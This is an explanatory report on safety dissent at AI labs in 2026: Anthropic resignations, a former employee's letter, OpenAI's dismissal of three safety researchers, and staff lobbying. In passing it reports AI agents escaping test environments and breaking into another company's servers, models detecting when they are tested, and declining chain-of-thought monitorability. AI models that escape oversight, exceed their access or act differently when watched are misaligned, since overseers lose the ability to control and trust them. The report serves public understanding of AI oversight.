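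Sharma did not mention the policy change, though the timing suggests a link. He praised his colleagues' integrity and willingness to make difficult decisions, and did not describe any decision that went wrong. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked the letter for its "extreme vagueposting".

Sharma was vague partly because of confidentiality agreements. In a footnote, he says they stopped him from sharing two internal documents in which he had described the pressures in more detail, one of them about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He kept the rule that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had described as the one red line. As a result, colleagues who had read the documents could judge his complaint properly, but the public got a general warning that was easy to mock.

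### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The danger became less hypothetical between February and September. Anthropic and OpenAI announced within about a week of each other that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates his post on X to the Monday, but the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) both say Tuesday. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous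 amounts of data. His job was to make models more capable, and he had no formal responsibility for safety.

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but he criticised them for different things. He thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which the company could in principle correct by listening to its safety staff. He thought Anthropic's staff already understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would behave as responsibly.

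In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He called the company irresponsible because he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also said that models now routinely detected when people were testing them, which makes a good test result less reassuring. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he was better placed to describe the mood there than to say how its leaders had handled earlier disputes.

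It is hard to accuse him of acting for money. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, which, according to Fortune (2026), protected him from the charge of getting rich from the stock market listing while telling others to stop. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic. He left the industry altogether and called for a coordinated slowdown, which he thought might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

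Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 and about a million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, because public opinion had turned against data centres in the months before. He also warns that repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. So the larger audience does not make Coxon's warning more credible than the earlier ones.

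### Colleagues who agreed with him and stayed

Some Anthropic staff agreed with Coxon, which was more unusual than the resignation itself. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and that Anthropic was "trying its best" but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. He later clarified that he considered current models low-risk and was worried about future ones that improve themselves. Joe Benton, who has since left for METR, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

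Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is a personal judgement, and some serious researchers put the risk close to zero. But others in the field have given similar estimates. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. The survey did not use Hubinger's ten-year limit, so he is more worried than a direct comparison of the figures suggests.

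Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on the oversight of AI systems, gave the fullest account of why people this worried about AI keep building it. Writing in a personal capacity, he attributed this to commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise build the technology less safely or abuse it. He wrote that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align them. "Insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment research that they can align their successors better than people can align the current ones. He also said that many staff at AI developers desperately wanted to slow down.

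Coxon and the colleagues who stayed hardly disagree on the facts. The Next Web presents Coxon as having decided that the reasons for continuing the race were not good enough, and Hubinger as having decided that they were. This goes further than the evidence. Marks says only that he stays because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely. Someone could stay for that reason and still think the race is a terrible mistake.

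Anthropic had not responded to Coxon by the following day, though it had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading labs to deliberately slow down. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported the call, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported it more cautiously. Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, thought the call was dubious. But by then Anthropic's leaders were publicly saying much of what Coxon had said when he left, and the argument had moved on to whether they would trust their competitors enough to act on it.

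### Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues

Zarkesh took up that question in the letter to former colleagues, which appeared on Zarkesh's website on 26 November 2026 and was revised on 1 December. Zarkesh, who had left partly because of doubts that the world was better off with Anthropic in it, argued that the company had done harm in two ways.

Zarkesh argued that Anthropic had accelerated the race by pushing the frontier forward itself, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and by helping Chinese labs through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Zarkesh also argued that Anthropic's hawkish views of its competitors and of China had made cooperation harder, and listed safety policies that it had dropped because of competition. One was the pause commitment. Another was a decision to end an arrangement under which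 Anthropic keeps no record of how business customers use its models. Zarkesh presumably counts the reversal of that decision as a loss for safety because records help a company spot misuse.

The letter contains little evidence about how much Anthropic has sped up the race. OpenAI and Google had plenty of reasons to compete with each other, and Chinese labs could have learned from other companies' models. Any speeding-up would also have to be weighed against Anthropic's published alignment research and its work on regulation, which Zarkesh acknowledges. The claim that the company's net effect has been bad is therefore more a considered suspicion than a finding.

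Zarkesh is more convincing about Anthropic's incentive to think badly of its competitors. Coxon had earlier told Axios that there was sometimes perhaps "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". Two people who did different jobs at Anthropic described the same tendency within three months of each other, although Zarkesh may have read Coxon's interview first.

This distrust matters most when labs try to agree on a slower pace. Suppose the two labs in the earlier example could agree not to hurry. A lab that puts the danger from its rival's victory at 30% should accept only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 38%. If it puts the danger at 12%, it should accept as long as it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 86%. A lab that exaggerates how dangerous its competitors are will turn down agreements that would have made everyone safer, even by its own more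 sober estimates.

Zarkesh saw a promising sign in OpenAI's publication of its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text. Labs normally guard these figures closely because they reveal how fast their basic models are improving. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", since OpenAI could not be sure that anyone would reciprocate. A shared limit on progress could be based on such figures. But Zarkesh conceded that the measure might suit OpenAI commercially, and that it is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, because later training and safeguards matter so much. Any mechanism will face reasonable objections, and Zarkesh worries that Anthropic will find it hard to tell whether it is raising them for safety or to protect its lead.

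The letter does not ask Anthropic to shut down. Zarkesh thinks that the company is in an extraordinary position to influence how AI develops, and that it no longer needs to think poorly of its competitors to justify its existence.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has a substantial safety staff, including Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah, and some of them discuss AI risk freely in public. They work inside a very large company whose main business is not frontier AI. They have mostly spoken out about the industry or the government. In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter backing Anthropic against pressure from the US Department of War. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026).

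The best-known person to leave Google over AI risk is Geoffrey Hinton, who left in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He has put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Hinton was a famous researcher near the end of his career, not a member of a safety team, and he used his freedom to warn about the technology as a whole. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's Hassabis, like Anthropic's Amodei, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators. A safety researcher who asked Google DeepMind to slow down would therefore probably get the same answer as one at Anthropic.

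Less is known about Meta. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, includes Meta among the companies whose employees signed the July 2026 call to pace AI development, so some of its staff are worried enough to speak up. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, was probably sceptical of such concerns, because he thought human-level AI was still far off.

xAI's reported safety team of two or three is too small to supply many public dissenters. Clark does not name it among the signatories' employers, though his list ends with "among others". Musk's support for Amodei's essay shows that he is willing to endorse a slowdown in public, but it says little about whether anyone at xAI could delay a launch.

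Several things probably explain why these three companies have had few public disputes. None of them began with a promise to put safety first, so an employee who resigns cannot accuse them of breaking one. Reporters are less interested for the same reason, and Axios found Coxon's departure "particularly striking" because Anthropic has a reputation for caution. Large companies also have press offices that can withdraw permission to speak, which was one of Nanda's worries. And because people who fear extinction from AI can choose their employer, those most likely to protest may never have joined Meta or xAI. A lab with few public disputes might therefore have safety staff who are content, safety staff who are afraid to speak, or hardly any safety staff.

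### Is open dissent a sign of health?

There is a good case that open criticism inside Anthropic is a healthy sign, because problems are easier to fix when people can talk about them. Hubinger and Marks said publicly, under their own names and just before a stock market listing, that their employer had no adequate plan for the most dangerous technology it hoped to build. At OpenAI in 2024, nearly all such criticism came from people who had left, many of whom had signed agreements not to criticise the company. Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", so bad news at Anthropic evidently reaches the company's leaders. Anthropic has since delayed its next large training run, moved many capabilities researchers to safety work and agreed to admit outside evaluators.

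Some critics suspect that such warnings are advertising, because they make the products sound powerful and invite regulation that would favour big companies. That may be part of why executives tolerate the warnings, but it doesn't explain well why people make them. A company that wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to ask its head of alignment science to announce that it was not on track.

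The writer Cal Newport takes the opposite view. He was stunned that employees of an American company could publicly say they believed they were building a weapon of mass destruction. If engineers at a chemical plant put the chance that it would wipe out the town at more than 10%, nobody would praise the plant for letting them say so. On this view, Marks's remark about senior staff is alarming, because if the leaders are already more worried than everyone else, they learn nothing new from dissent and have carried on anyway. The employees who speak out may even make the situation easier to accept, as the dissenting officials in President Johnson's administration did.

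Both readings can be right, because a company may be good at letting people speak and bad at acting on what they say. Anthropic does well on candour, at least compared with OpenAI. But as long as its willingness to stop depends on its competitors, it falls short of the nuclear industry's standard of putting safety first. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly calls its safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. He thinks the company looks good to people who believe that careful work by people who care will be enough, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder.

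Decisions that required Anthropic to sacrifice something would be better evidence than anything its employees post. The delayed training run is the best candidate so far, because the company gave up time in a race it says it must not lose. Zarkesh credits Anthropic for the delay but does not say whether employees' objections caused it.

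## Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers in 2026?

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In September, within weeks of the dismissals, senior researchers at Anthropic had criticised their employer in public and kept their jobs. OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed mishandled sensitive information. The three say they worked with outside safety organisations in ways the company had long encouraged, and that its stated reasons were a pretext. OpenAI has published too few details for outsiders to tell who is right, though some of the simpler explanations look unlikely.

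### The three researchers

Korbak and Balesni had both helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the incident, and Korbak was their technical contact.

He mainly worked on the monitorability of AI reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer or act. Monitorability is how reliably developers can detect cheating or harmful plans by reading this "chain of thought". Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in a letter after their dismissal, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's Astra-class models and that Korbak had investigated why.

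Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misalignment. At OpenAI he tested models for misalignment and led talks with people outside the company about joint commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Wang had been an OpenAI intern in 2019 and led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning in 2025. She helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to the letter, she also coined the term "pacing", which *Pacing the Frontier* made popular, and 394 OpenAI employees signed that petition.

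All three were well connected outside OpenAI before they joined. They had started a position paper on monitorability with people from across the industry, and two of them were its lead authors. OpenAI presumably hired them partly for those connections.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI said in its first statement that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken "the trust essential to our work", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not identify the information or the procedures. A day later, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

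The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, and posted it on X on 8 October. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an unnamed research leader had told staff in a memo the day before the post that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. The leader added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

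OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October. It said the three had broken "clear policies" and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", ABC News reported. It also said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026).

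If that last statement is true, the researchers could disprove every allegation they know about and still have deserved to be fired. But they cannot answer a charge that nobody has described to them, and outsiders cannot judge it. OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little, so its silence is not a sign that it has no evidence. Describing a leaked secret can spread it further, and employers seldom publish their evidence against former staff, partly because the staff might sue.

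### The allegations one by one

Most of what the public knows about the separate allegations comes from the people OpenAI fired. Each described the reason they were given when they were fired, and in their joint letter they also responded to rumours among the staff. OpenAI might word the allegations differently, or rely on only some of them. The table compares the two accounts as of the end of October.

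| Subject | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with METR | It was Korbak's job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Which messages OpenAI objected to |
| Material for cross-company work | Balesni removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | No specific reply | What the material contained and who approved it |
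| An executive's email | Wang opened it by accident and reported this within minutes | No specific reply | Whether company records support her |
| A leaked article | None of the three was the source | No specific reply | Who the source was |
| Signal chats | They gave no confidential information to outsiders | Reportedly, it suspected a leak of model designs | What the messages said |

#### Contact with METR

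*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak's account of his last day. OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that the way he had communicated with METR was the only reason anyone gave for firing him. He says nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and he got nothing in writing.

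Nobody disputes that it was Korbak's job, but there is disagreement about how he did it. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented and says that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". This makes it more believable that he could not tell where the limits were, but it also gave him a good reason to ask before sharing anything doubtful and to record the answer. The letter does not say whether he did either.

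OpenAI has not been clear about whether the dismissals involved METR. It did not link the two when it answered Fortune's questions, but it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the three researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. METR could probably clear up some of the uncertainty, but it declined to comment. It depends on OpenAI for access and has its own confidential information to protect.

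#### Material for cross-company work

Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, checked in with his managers, and discussed the work with board members and top executives. He understood that senior people supported it.

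The aim does seem to have had senior support at OpenAI. According to the letter, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said publicly that "we want to prevent a race into unmonitorable architectures", meaning model designs whose reasoning people could not follow. But supporting the aim is not the same as approving every document that serves it. Removing sensitive details also takes judgement. Suppose a document omits a model's name and all its test results but mentions that a new training method made the reasoning harder to read. A safety researcher might think the document harmless even though a competitor's engineer could learn from it which method to try.

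#### The executive's email

Wang admits opening a sensitive email meant for an executive. She says OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and that she asked IT to remove that access when she no longer needed it. IT did not do so, and the executive's messages appeared among her own with nothing to distinguish them. When she opened one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again.

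This is the easiest of the accounts to check, because OpenAI should have the requests to IT and her message to the executive. She would have been foolish to invent details that the company could quickly refute. If she is telling the truth, this episode alone was a very weak reason to dismiss her, and OpenAI either had other reasons or treated her harshly.

#### The leaked article

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about OpenAI's Astra model and concerns that it was harder to monitor. The three researchers deny being the source and say they do not know who was. They argue that they had no reason to leak it because the story undermined their own talks about limits on such designs. This is plausible, since companies will not negotiate candidly with someone who might brief reporters, but a person who had lost faith in private talks might still leak to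 create public pressure. The letter also mentions a rumour about "a shared board-level memo", which the researchers say OpenAI never raised with them.

#### The Signal chats

More details appeared later in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

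Redwood was one of the two organisations investigating the Hugging Face incident, so at least Korbak's contact with its staff was not suspicious in itself. The disappearing messages look worse, because they destroy evidence that could have settled the matter. But many people use them out of ordinary caution, as Ilya Sutskever did when he sent OpenAI's directors his memo about Sam Altman in a disappearing email.

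Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of leaking. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 researchers who talk to outsiders leak secrets, and that 9 of those 10 use disappearing messages, as do 36 of the 90 who don't leak. Then only 9 of the 45 users are leakers, so finding the setting on someone's phone would raise the chance that they leak from 10% to 20%. That justifies asking questions but not much more. If OpenAI forbids disappearing messages for work, using them would itself be a violation, though a much less serious one than leaking a model's design.

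### Retaliation, a real breach, or stricter rules?

It seems unlikely that OpenAI fired the researchers just because they worried about AI risk. Hundreds of its employees had signed a public call for tools to slow AI development, and Pachocki, one of its senior leaders, had called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

Balesni believes, more narrowly, that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He could be right if OpenAI lets employees raise general worries about safety but objects when their work threatens a valuable product. A model design that is cheaper or more capable but harder to monitor would be such a product, and two of the three were working against that kind of design. But nobody has published evidence that an executive wanted them gone for this reason.

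OpenAI's explanation would be quite ordinary if it could be confirmed. The design of a frontier model is among a lab's most valuable secrets, and someone had just given a reporter information about one. A researcher who passed such details to a friend at a safety organisation would have broken the trust that other safety staff need for access, even if he meant well. Many safety advocates would agree that firing him was necessary.

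A third possibility is that OpenAI became much stricter after the Astra article about contacts it had previously tolerated, and then judged the summer's conduct by the new standard. This fits more of the published facts than either of the other explanations. Both sides could then be honest when managers see violations and the researchers say that they followed "the working norms of the time". The researchers hint at this when they complain that what was normal "last month" now seems to be grounds for dismissal. This explanation is only an inference from the timing, and it would be wrong if OpenAI has clear proof of a leak.

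The researchers' statements are also somewhat stronger evidence than OpenAI's, because the researchers made specific claims about requests, approvals and meetings that people at OpenAI could contradict, while OpenAI has made general claims that nobody outside the company can test. But the researchers chose which incidents to describe, so their letter could be accurate and still omit the incident most damaging to them.

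### Are their colleagues afraid to speak?

The researchers write that the dismissals, and what OpenAI has said about them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang went further on X, writing that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". She also said staff were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three.

No one has independently measured this fear. The three no longer worked at OpenAI, so they relied on what former colleagues told them, and the colleagues who stayed in touch were probably those most upset about the dismissals. OpenAI replied that it encourages critical debate about safety and considers it essential.

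Fear could spread even if the dismissals were justified, because the staff don't know what the offence was. Suppose an alignment researcher at OpenAI talks to METR, uses Signal, shares edited drafts with friends at other labs, complains to her managers about monitorability, and helps with an executive's inbox, as the dismissed researchers did. Even if only one of these habits could get her fired, she doesn't know which, so the safe course is to give up all five, including the ones OpenAI says it values. OpenAI could prevent most of this by briefly telling staff which rule the three had broken, even if it left out the secret information.

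OpenAI's response to the letter's recommendations should also have reassured people somewhat. The researchers asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, avoid making models harder to monitor, and protect open discussion between its researchers and the rest of the field. Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 9 October the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

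The third recommendation was partly to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI agreed with the recommendations but insisted that the three researchers had broken "clear policies". These positions are compatible, since a company can have clear rules about secrets without having clear rules about evaluators. But this makes it more important to know which rules the researchers broke.

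### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. According to Constantin, they asked him to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight, and to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November, covering what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They asked, too, whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

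The lawmakers described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with an outside safety group. That description helps the researchers politically but does not quite match their own account. Whistleblowers reveal wrongdoing that an organisation would prefer to hide, whereas the three say they revealed nothing confidential and were doing their jobs.

The lawmakers had their own reason to value employees who talk to outsiders. Rep. Casar had first written to OpenAI in August about the Hugging Face incident. According to a follow-up letter from his office, the company's reply referred him to its talk at a security conference, its blog post and technical reports, and the investigation by METR and Redwood. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers complained that the reply did not mention two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring months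 before the breach. OpenAI had used the METR investigation to answer Congress about a month before it dismissed Korbak, who had been METR's contact. The company had thus benefited from his work with outsiders, though this does not show that he kept to the rules.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 The Information reported that it had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months earlier. It suggests that the leak might have concerned the company's secret reasoning project, because OpenAI's only major recent leak was about that project and both men's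 work fitted the subject. Izmailov's account is much less well known.

In the podcast interview that Mowshowitz summarised in June 2024, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI fired him over the security memo he had sent to the board, which dealt particularly with spying by the Chinese Communist Party. He says HR warned him for sharing the memo and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

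The company later went through his communications and settled on the brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers. It also accused him of being unhelpful during the investigation because he could not remember whom he had sent the document to. He thought this unfair, since anyone with access to the Google document could look up its readers.

According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI also disliked the way he had engaged on policy. He had told people outside the company, including a think tank, that AGI would probably become a government project. He says such conversations were normal at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz reports that several dozen former colleagues confirmed this.

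Aschenbrenner says investigators asked him about his views on safety, whether the Superalignment team was loyal to the company, and what he had done during the board crisis. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return. He agreed that the directors should resign, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them. The investigators' questions have no obvious bearing on whether he leaked a document, so if he remembers them correctly, the company was also trying to gauge his loyalty.

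He lost his job shortly before his first shares were due to vest. OpenAI offered to let him have the shares, worth nearly $1 million, if he signed its exit documents, but he refused. Mowshowitz thought the timing was unlikely to be a coincidence and that, if the account was complete, the leak was at best a pretext. But this is his own account of why he was dismissed, and he conceded that he could have been more diplomatic. In July 2024 OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. That contradicts his statement that someone told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the security memo. Outsiders have no written record of that conversation to check.

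In both cases, OpenAI examined researchers' private or working communications and found contacts with outsiders that it considered a breach, while the researchers insisted that everyone worked that way. Aschenbrenner and Balesni each say they removed sensitive material before sharing a document. But Aschenbrenner had embarrassed management in front of the board, and nothing comparable has come to light about the three researchers fired in 2026. On the other hand, he had chosen his outside readers himself, whereas OpenAI had invited METR in and made Korbak responsible for talking to it.

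### When talking to outsiders is part of the job

Some safety work cannot be done within one company. METR could not have understood OpenAI's records without someone to explain them, and rival labs cannot agree to keep their models' reasoning readable unless their staff discuss how they are building those models. Joshua Achiam's "one red line" against sharing confidential information works only if people can tell what they may not share. This is obvious to most product engineers, who have little reason to discuss their work with outsiders, but safety researchers who deal with evaluators come close to that line every day.

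Suppose an outside evaluator asks a lab's safety researcher whether a worrying behaviour also appears in the next model. A full answer would reveal something about an unreleased product, but a refusal could lead the evaluator to the wrong conclusion about a danger. She asks her manager over coffee, and he thinks a general answer will be fine, so she sends one. Three months later, after an unrelated leak, a company investigator reads her message and decides that it revealed too much. She broke no written rule and had her manager's informal approval, but he may not remember the conversation or may not want to acknowledge it.

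People who do a lot of this work are almost bound to send something that a strict investigator would dislike. If a researcher exchanges 200 messages with evaluators, and each has a 1% chance of looking improper later, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.99^200) and about a 60% chance that two or more will. For a colleague who sends only five messages, the chance of at least one is about 5%. OpenAI's statement that the three broke its policies more than once is therefore weak evidence of unusual carelessness, unless the violations were serious. If the company searches everyone's messages after a leak, most of the doubtful ones it finds will come from people whose job was to talk to outsiders.

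An employer in that position has a great deal of discretion. It can overlook doubtful messages from someone it likes and dismiss someone it doesn't for the same thing, perhaps without noticing. The employee cannot show that it treated her differently without seeing her colleagues' messages. Honest managers and honest researchers can therefore disagree completely about a dismissal. This is also why the questions Aschenbrenner says he faced about loyalty are more troubling than the complaint about his document.

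In their letter, the researchers ask for clearer limits and for "high-trust, high-bandwidth" work with third parties, but these requests partly conflict. Fast, informal conversation is useful because nobody has to approve each sentence, and a company that wrote its rules just after a damaging leak would probably want to approve many of them. Researchers would then know exactly what they were allowed to say, but outside evaluators might learn less from them.

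## What have internal advocates changed?

Employees who wanted more caution got much of what they asked for in 2026, but they were seldom the only people asking. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, state lawmakers were writing AI laws, and the public was growing more hostile to the industry. Staff changed a decision only if the company would have decided differently without them. Nobody can test this directly, so judging their influence depends largely on who asked first and what other pressures favored the same decision.

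### Brockman's second donation

The best-documented success concerned personal political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and it backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. It had said that Brockman and his wife Anna would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that they never gave the second half.

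Brockman said he was giving in a personal capacity, but OpenAI employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. On 1 June OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which stated that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days later Brockman told staff in a Slack message he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He added that he and his wife had no plans to give more "at this time".

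Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff, and Brockman's message supports this by nearly naming them as the reason. But there are other possible reasons. The money was already late, since the super PAC had expected it by the end of March, and Brockman had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. A rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, claimed that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed his mind. It had an interest in saying so, since OpenAI employees had announced in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for it.

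OpenAI employees also backed a congressional candidate whom Brockman, the company's president, opposed. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that the biggest donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores and groups supporting him. Bores was running in New York and favoured the right of states to regulate AI safety.

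The staff probably influenced Brockman, but the practical effect was small. Leading the Future still had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI itself gave up nothing.

### State bills and OpenAI's lobbying

Researchers and other staff also told Curi (2026), for *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that they had helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Curi reports that the company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

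An OpenAI spokesperson agreed that there was a lot of internal debate, but said the company's positions ultimately depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how quickly it was advancing. The two explanations overlap, because researchers are the ones who see what the technology does, and someone has to convince executives that a worrying result calls for a law. They differ on whether the same results would have changed the company's positions if its researchers had stayed out of politics.

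Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash, and that once some regulation looked inevitable, shaping the rules made more sense than fighting them. This explains OpenAI's late support for the California bill at least as well as a staff campaign does. The evidence that staff influenced the bills comes from one article and from people who would like to have had that influence, so it is much weaker than the evidence about the donation.

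Some people who dislike the researchers' influence also think it is real. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led in driving policy. According to her sources, policymakers in Washington are frustrated with AI companies that change position on a proposal. These critics have no reason to flatter the staff, though they may find it easier to blame researchers than to accept that executives have changed their minds. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to an accord it had just signed with the president.

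The officials' complaint is partly fair, because a government negotiating with a company needs to know that its executives can deliver what they promise. Curi reports that researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. But any company that moves from opposing regulation to supporting it will look inconsistent for a while, whatever its reasons, and officials who preferred the old position will be more annoyed by the change than those who prefer the new one.

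### *Pacing the Frontier*

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to have the option later (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

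The number of signatories grew quickly at first. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 on the first day, and Mowshowitz counted 1,224 on the second. By 30 July there were 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August, and Nolan still reported "more than 1,300" in September.

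Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's calculation of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the evening of 28 July. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories and approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 of 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 of 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 of 10,200 |

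The letter mattered because its signatories included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Its support among staff was much narrower than in November 2023, when about nine in ten OpenAI employees threatened to leave.

The letter is a poor test of whether staff can sway reluctant managers, because so many leaders signed it. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on their own managers, as in 2023. The reader doubted that this one would sway a US government unwilling to give international bodies a say over an important military technology. The same reader compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters very useful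 because they make it easier for officials to justify acting.

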